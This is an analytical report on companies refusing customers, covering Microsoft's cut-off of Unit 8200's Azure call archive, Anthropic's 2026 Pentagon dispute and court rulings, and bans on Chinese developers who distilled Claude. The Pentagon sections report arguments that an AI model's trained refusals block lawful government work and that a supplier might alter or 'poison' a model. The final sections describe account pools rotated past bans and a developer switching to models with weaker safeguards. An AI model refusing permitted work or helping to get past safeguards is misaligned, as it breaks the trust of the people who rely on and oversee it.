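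The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call revealed the project on 6 August 2025. They reported that the unit had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance* recounts that with Azure the unit could store millions of calls a day, and that it usually kept the recordings for about a month. This is an unusually clear example of uplift because the unit apparently could not have built this archive on its own machines, whereas a police department could run much the same search without Amazon.

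People disagree about whether the archive did harm on balance. The investigation's sources said the archive helped prepare airstrikes and shaped military operations in Gaza and the West Bank. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access* reports that the Israeli military says it used the technology to track terrorism and other security threats. Both accounts could be true, and even someone who accepts the military's purpose can think that recording everybody's calls does great harm to the millions suspected of nothing.

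### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. But Microsoft could not easily detect breaches of this rule because, like other cloud hosts, it sees little of its customers' work, and it says it does not look at their content in this type of investigation. AI developers that have banned surveillance operators from their chatbots could detect breaches more easily because they could read what the operators typed.

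In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and cited internal Microsoft data that tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200 (Manila Bulletin, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). Microsoft reviewed its work for Israel and said in May that, as far as it knew, it had kept its human rights commitments. It reached a different conclusion only after the Guardian's investigation.

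For the new review, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the firm examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the stored calls. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper and admitted that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain while respecting its customer's privacy.

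That explanation is only partly satisfactory, because some Microsoft staff may have known more than headquarters did. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Senior people at Microsoft worried that staff at the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open about what they knew, and the inquiry looked at whether some had felt torn between the company and the military after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft says Nadella did not know the unit was storing intercepted calls.

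Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after a team from abroad examined the branch's dealings with the Defence Ministry. Several other managers left as well. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Microsoft France would run the branch temporarily, but company sources denied this to Ynet. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* describes the same review. Microsoft's account of the inquiry, published in June, does not mention the departures.

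In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises closer review of national security contracts before they are signed, new guidance on employees who hold foreign security clearances, and a way for staff to report concerns anonymously. These measures would help Microsoft learn what its employees know, but would not let it see what a customer stores. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* notes that outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than criticism from staff, had prompted Microsoft to act.

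### What Microsoft switched off, and what continued

On 25 September 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions held by the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit or list the services. Microsoft later said it had given the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use complied with its terms.

Most of the relationship continued. In June 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it still supplied the Defence Ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including language translation. It also still helped protect Israel from cyberattacks. Amnesty International welcomed the cut-off but called on Microsoft to examine all its contracts with Israel. In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according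 to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026).

In December 2026, two advocacy groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch privacy regulator to investigate Microsoft's role in an Israeli government app that Palestinians use to apply for permits to work, seek medical care or visit relatives, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The groups submitted internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower, which they say show that servers in the Netherlands handle some of the app's tracking and identification functions. Microsoft replied that it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions, but that it did not monitor customers' workloads for privacy reasons, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski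 nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). If the documents are accurate, Microsoft has again learned about a customer's conduct from outsiders, though this time one of its own employees supplied the evidence.

### Where the recordings went

The unit had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of recorded calls in a Dutch data centre. It seems to have moved them out of the country within days of the Guardian's report in August, about seven weeks before Microsoft's cut-off. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report carried in the Irish Examiner, cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions. Microsoft's own summary mentions the plan only as something the press had reported, so the evidence for Amazon as the destination still comes from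 unnamed sources.

Israeli officials said the unit had expected the cut-off, backed up its data and lost no capability. A military would probably say so whether or not it was true, since admitting damage would encourage campaigners to press other suppliers. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reported at the time that there was no easy alternative, because switching providers meant moving vast amounts of data, adapting to another platform and retraining staff, which could take months.

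The effect on Palestinians depends on what the unit could do during those months. If it had to fall back on its own servers, it may have recorded far fewer people for a while, perhaps only suspects, as it had before Azure. If another cloud was ready, the recording may hardly have paused. Nobody outside the military has shown which happened. At most, the refusal could have returned the unit to its earlier, narrower surveillance, and only if every other large cloud company had also refused.

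Amazon and Google may not be free to refuse. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* cites leaked Finance Ministry documents indicating that the contract prohibits them from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service. A company that restricted use anyway would face legal action and heavy penalties. According to the same investigation, Amazon and Google won the contract over Microsoft partly because of these terms.

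Google said its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract and that nothing had changed. Amazon said it could not see its customers' workloads. The Finance Ministry would not discuss the terms, but said the companies had "stringent contractual obligations" that protect Israel's vital interests. It is also unclear whether Nimbus would cover the unit's archive. Ynet describes the military's cloud as a separate system, but security sources told the investigation that the army has used Nimbus extensively. If the recordings did move to a supplier that has given up its right to object by contract, the refusal left companies with less control over them.

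### Refusing a class of buyers and cutting off one customer

Amazon did not have to investigate anybody before it stopped selling face comparison to police, because the rule applied to careless and careful departments alike. But the rule also blocked legitimate searches, so Amazon soon needed exceptions for missing children. Microsoft's decision blocked few legitimate uses, because it applied to particular subscriptions and left the ministry's other work alone. But Microsoft needed evidence of a breach, which took years to reach the people who could act on it.

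Refusal should hurt an existing customer more than a new one. A police department that had never used Rekognition had nothing to move and could start with NEC or Clearview instead. Unit 8200 had thousands of terabytes in a system that Microsoft had adapted to the unit's needs. That dependence gave Microsoft leverage, but only until the unit expected a refusal. The unit had warning from the Guardian's article, and Microsoft announced its review on 15 August while the services were still running. An immediate suspension would have disrupted the surveillance more, but Microsoft would have been cutting off a government over a newspaper report it had not yet checked, and customers with nothing to hide would reasonably have wondered whether their own data was safe.

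Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argues that technology companies can act as a check on state surveillance where courts and internal watchdogs defer to the security services. He also warns that companies have no special competence to decide which security programmes are justified, and that agencies will stop relying on outside companies that can cut them off at will. He asks whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should also worry about the agency's use of Word and Excel. Microsoft withdrew only the services that supported the mass recording of calls. That is defensible, though the translation services it still sells could also be useful for monitoring calls.

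Israel's defence establishment seems to have reacted much as Berger feared. The Israel Democracy Institute called the episode a "warning shot" and noted that the authority to switch off much of the country's digital infrastructure lies in the United States. Globes reported estimates that by May 2026 defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. A smaller contract would leave Microsoft with much less to withdraw if it objected to something else the ministry was doing.

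## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for every purpose the law allows. It wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly meaning weapons that kill without a person making the decision. Google and Microsoft had lost military business after their refusals, but their customers did little more than take their work elsewhere. Anthropic's customer, the US government, went further. It declared the company a risk to national security, told every federal agency to stop using its products and tried to bar military contractors from dealing with it at all.

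### The two limits

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

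Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always excluded the two uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these exclusions, and it could not see what the military typed. Claude Gov contained a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

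In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", meaning that the supplier sets no limits beyond those in the law. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for buying AI. Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule, which is harder for a department to grant than a concession in a single contract.

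Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the terms.

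### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, except that those relying on it, like the Pentagon, had six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and the government's personnel office were removing Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had rejected a request to use it.

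A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls its use against Anthropic unprecedented. Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10, a defence procurement law, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice on 4 March but did not see the formal determination until 19 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March and the appeals court to 6 March, so the deadline fell at the beginning of September.

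Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, after the President and Hegseth had announced the decision. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) connects this complaint to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

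The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had no basis in law. They also described the section 3252 designation as much narrower than his post. According to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that a military contractor could keep using Claude for its other customers, and could even write software for a national security system with Claude under a general licence, unless the Pentagon separately told it to stop. In the first weeks, however, most contractors had only the post to guide them, and some law firms advised them to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

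### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 act. In California, Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider bans on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of that order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order a resounding victory. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did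 Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* objected that the judges had not endorsed what Hegseth did.

Lin's final ruling of 27 August mostly favoured Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on officials' own words, including Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the post that announced the designation. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, and that arguing openly over a contract is not sabotage.

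Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued that the danger was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" future versions. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

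On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function to the government. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and those restrictions had repeatedly blocked government users' requests, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no way to switch Claude off remotely, but the military will need newer models, and the company shapes each one in training.

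The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. On the missing notice, the judges thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, because Anthropic had since asked Hegseth to reconsider and he had refused on 3 June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" refers to deliberate deception, because the statute lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. The majority's reading seems very broad. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under that reading the Pentagon could probably designate any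 of them if it could show that the refusals mattered to national security.

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than the results suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition. They disagree about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, whereas Katsas and Rao thought the refused contract term explained the exclusion. Both explanations fit the timing, because Anthropic refused the term and published its reasons on the same day. The breadth of the response supports Lin's finding, because a department that only wanted a supplier with different terms would not have needed to stop the Treasury from using Claude.

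On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge to Pentagon Supply Chain* (2026), the company argues, among other things, that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and gives an American company less protection than foreign terrorist organisations receive. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force in the meantime.

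### Who replaced Anthropic, and on what terms

The Pentagon had alternatives before the deadline passed. News broke on 23 February that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google followed in April. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven or eight companies, depending on the news report. Arranging a replacement for Google in 2018 took months, but the Pentagon had a signed substitute for Anthropic on the day of the break, so s in the formula, the chance of finding a substitute, was effectively 1.

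Whether the substitute was as harmful (q) depends partly on the terms of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI published extracts on 28 February and, after public criticism, added stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. It has not published the whole contract.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Offered to drop all restrictions except two | All lawful purposes |
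| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law, including through purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, need a separate agreement |
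| Supplier's control | None over an installed model, and no view of prompts | Runs in the cloud only, with OpenAI's own safety filters and security-cleared staff |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differ most on weapons. Anthropic's ban would apply even to legal autonomous weapons, while OpenAI's applies only where a rule already requires human control, and Pentagon policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only arrangement keeps its models out of such weapons because the weapons would need to run a model on board. The arrangement does make it harder to use the models in a missile or a small drone, but a model on a distant server could still choose targets for a weapon with a good connection.

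OpenAI's surveillance terms are closer to what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, also emphasised how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026). OpenAI's amendment covers one of the best-known gaps, the purchase of personal data that the government would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. But the Pentagon's lawyers could use the words "intentional" and "consistent with applicable law" to argue that a particular programme is allowed.

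OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic was to notice a breach, if its filters and staff work as it describes. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but it had no way of checking whether they were followed. In a message to employees, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. Outsiders cannot test either company's account without seeing the contract and the system in use.

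### What the break delayed and what it cost

The Pentagon found another supplier in a day, but removing Claude took longer. The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and Claude remained in military use, including in the Maven system. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported the military's assurance that people made the final decisions. The Pentagon was relying in wartime on a supplier it had officially called hostile. This casts some doubt on its claim of urgency, though it also shows how hard it is to replace a model already in use.

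Replacing Claude involves some unavoidable work. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted for its security clearance. The Pentagon and the cloud companies also test every new Claude model before they install it, using prompts that imitate its real tasks. A replacement presumably needs similar tests, and contractors that built software around Claude have to rebuild and recheck it. A supplier that already holds the clearances can skip the vetting, which is the longest step, so the delay is at most 18 months and probably far shorter for OpenAI or Google.

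The courts also slowed the removal. National Review reported that the administration let employees and contractors continue using Claude after Lin's injunction in March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. The injunction may explain the difference, if the Pentagon started to cancel its contracts and then stopped.

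Many of the people who lost access to Claude had no connection with either prohibited use. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, the health department announced that it would disable Claude, and the nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work involving it. Trade associations told the court that members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. These were false positives, in the terms used for customer refusals, but the government imposed them, and Anthropic had been willing to serve all these users.

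Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from military contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers wrote to ask what the designation meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Reuters reported that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing. These figures are Anthropic's own, and as the plaintiff it gains from showing large losses.

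The government countered by pointing to Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring and its higher valuation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. The growth still shows that a well-known developer with many private customers could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, at least while a court blocked the wider ban. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

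For most of 2026, one part of the government excluded Anthropic as a security risk while other parts sought its help with security. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it first offered for defensive cybersecurity, and within two weeks Amodei was discussing it at the White House. Judge Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. The Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models in June was a separate matter.

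### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's strongest argument concerns reliability in combat. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, and a supplier's restrictions make that less certain. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic proposed that the military phone the company for permission when it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have been absurd in a fast-moving emergency. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. But Katsas took the wider concern seriously and wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. In his view, it is up to the President and the defence secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

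Another argument is that voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, wrote that "no company should be able to dictate the terms of war". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. After Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, repeated that a supplier of something the military depends on should not keep control over how it is lawfully used. He also conceded that "A company may criticize the government and decline its business." That concession weakens his case considerably, because Anthropic had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

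Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that it knew better than anybody how its own model fails, and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control. A manufacturer can similarly refuse to certify an aircraft engine for a use it considers unsafe without trying to command the air force. The comparison fits weapons well but surveillance less well, because part of Anthropic's objection to surveillance was that it would work. That objection rested on a political judgement that the law gives Americans too little protection, and although Anthropic may be right, it was not elected to make that judgement.

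Some writers on both sides would therefore have Congress decide the question. Thayer names Congress among the bodies that should set the terms of war. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job* argues from the other side that Anthropic is providing a check on the President that legislators ought to provide. If Congress prohibited both uses, "any lawful use" would exclude them and the dispute would be mostly resolved. If it expressly allowed them, Anthropic would have a weaker claim to be filling a gap. Until Congress does one or the other, "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon to apply old laws to a new technology and to interpret them itself, often in secret.

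### What harm the refusal averted

Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it kept supplying Claude for intelligence and military planning and would have signed a contract for nearly everything the Pentagon wanted. Because the refusal was never meant to keep AI out of war, the strikes on Iran don't show whether it succeeded or failed. In the formula, H is the harm those two uses would have caused if Anthropic had allowed them.

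H may have been small in 2026. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the refusal prevented little in the short run, and the Pentagon fought hard for a permission it had no plans to use. The dispute still made sense because each side was thinking of future officials and of who would decide when the technology improved. A limit that blocks nothing planned today could be valuable in five years, but only if it stays in the contract.

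No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has since used another company's model for either purpose. This is weak reassurance because the work would take place on classified networks, where Anthropic could not see what users were doing, and a surveillance programme might stay secret for years. The military's statement that people made the final decisions in Iran is relevant to autonomous weapons, but it is the military's own account and covers only one war.

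If either use does occur, the refusal will have changed which model does the work. That could reduce the harm if OpenAI's terms and filters hold, so that q is well below 1. But it could also increase the harm. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and if a substitute used under looser terms makes more mistakes, its errors could kill more people than Claude's would have. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this. Anthropic would at least avoid the complicity that Glover discusses.

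The effect on other suppliers may matter more. The refusal drew public attention to a clause that few people would otherwise have noticed, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days of signing. OpenAI would have been very unlikely to do so if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, as did former heads of the armed services and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta.

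Retaliation can discourage other companies from refusing. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Henderson warned that the company's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier considering refusal now risks not only losing the contract but also being banned across the government, unsettling its private customers and spending a year in court. If those risks persuade the next company to sign, the Pentagon will find it even easier to replace any company that refuses later.

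## Shutting out Chinese companies and other excluded regions

Anthropic was willing to allow the Pentagon nearly every use of Claude, but it refuses to serve companies controlled from China, whatever they want the model for. It also excludes Russia, Iran and other places, and OpenAI does not serve China either. These exclusions affect far more people than a dispute over one contract, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. Chinese AI developers have worked hard to get around the exclusions. Their efforts have produced unusually detailed evidence, though much of it comes from the companies that refuse to serve them.

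### The rules and the reasons for them

China has long blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not support access from there. But GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reports that Chinese developers could still use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. In June 2024 OpenAI warned these developers that it would cut off their API access, and the block on mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau began on 9 July, according to Radio Free Asia's *OpenAI cuts off access to users in China, Hong Kong and Macau*.

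OpenAI gave little explanation for the block, with a spokeswoman saying that the company was taking "additional steps" to block API traffic from regions it did not support. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) could not establish what had prompted the decision, but noted that the US government was pressing for tighter limits on Chinese access to AI. The block also had a large gap. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, said at the time that eligible customers in China could keep using them from data centres outside the country.

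Anthropic went further in September 2025 because Chinese companies were getting around its ban on using Claude inside China by buying access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled from an unsupported region, including any in which companies based there owned more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A software firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent lost access, but one with a large Chinese minority shareholder could remain a customer if that shareholder did not control it in some other way.

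In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic would soon impose a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the regional rules published in May with those published for November and found no difference. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, mostly clarifies existing rules. The regional rules exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and companies in which people or organisations from there hold a controlling stake. They also exclude employees of companies registered there, so someone working for a Russian firm from Lisbon may not use Claude.

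In 2025, Anthropic gave a security reason and a commercial reason for shutting out Chinese companies. The security reason is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever it operates and whatever its staff prefer. A subsidiary abroad might therefore use Claude to build something that ends up with the Chinese military. The commercial reason is that these companies could use Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

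Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the company wanted to keep its technology from Chinese military and intelligence users. The executive estimated the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic deserves some credit for sincerity if it gave up that much money. But the sales ban also hampers its competitors, and since either security or competition could motivate the same ban, we can't tell from the ban alone which mattered more.

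### Why excluded developers want access

A Chinese company may want Claude for the same reasons as anybody else, such as writing software or answering customers' questions. A Chinese AI developer has another reason, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a large set of questions and tasks, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Learning from worked examples takes much less computing power than discovering the same skills by trial and error.

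Chinese developers lack computing power because the United States restricts their access to advanced chips and is now tightening limits on remote use. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on US models' answers is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters article, describes a typical project from a November 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI released o1 two months after it blocked China, so o1's answers reached the researchers either despite the block or by a route it did not cover.

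Distillation is an ordinary technique that American developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models, and it is not illegal. It can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for powerful chips. Anthropic and OpenAI object when others build competing models by distilling theirs without permission, which their terms restrict. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities may spread without them.

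### The campaigns that Anthropic detected

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for roughly four-fifths of the exchanges. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven developers. Alibaba's campaign alone involved more than 151 million exchanges, and Anthropic called it the largest such attack it had measured.

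| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
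| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |
| SenseTime | None | No figure | | |

Part of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can count only the exchanges it noticed and traced. Anthropic also chose the periods. Not every exchange was training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work.

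Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check the attributions, but they are fairly specific. Anthropic matched details of some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people at work on their platforms. Anthropic also has a political interest, because it campaigns for strict controls on chip exports. It argued in February that much of China's rapid progress depends on American models, and that observers are wrong to take this progress as proof that the controls have failed.

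These figures are evidence that Anthropic enforces its exclusion and also that the exclusion failed. Anthropic found the accounts and banned them, but by then Claude had answered a very large number of requests. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. In February, Anthropic had described the same general pattern, in which a new account replaced each one it banned. The chance that the refusal holds (e in the formula) was close to zero for Alibaba for much of the spring and summer, even though Anthropic was continually refusing it.

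Anthropic may not always have wanted to cut a developer off at once. It discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic wrote that it gained "unprecedented visibility" into a campaign from data collection to launch, which suggests that it watched for some time, though it did not say when it acted. Banning the accounts at once would have ended that visibility, a drawback Egan and Heim warned about.

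Anthropic had more success in degrading the data the developers collected. It now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. But this displaced the effort to other models. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

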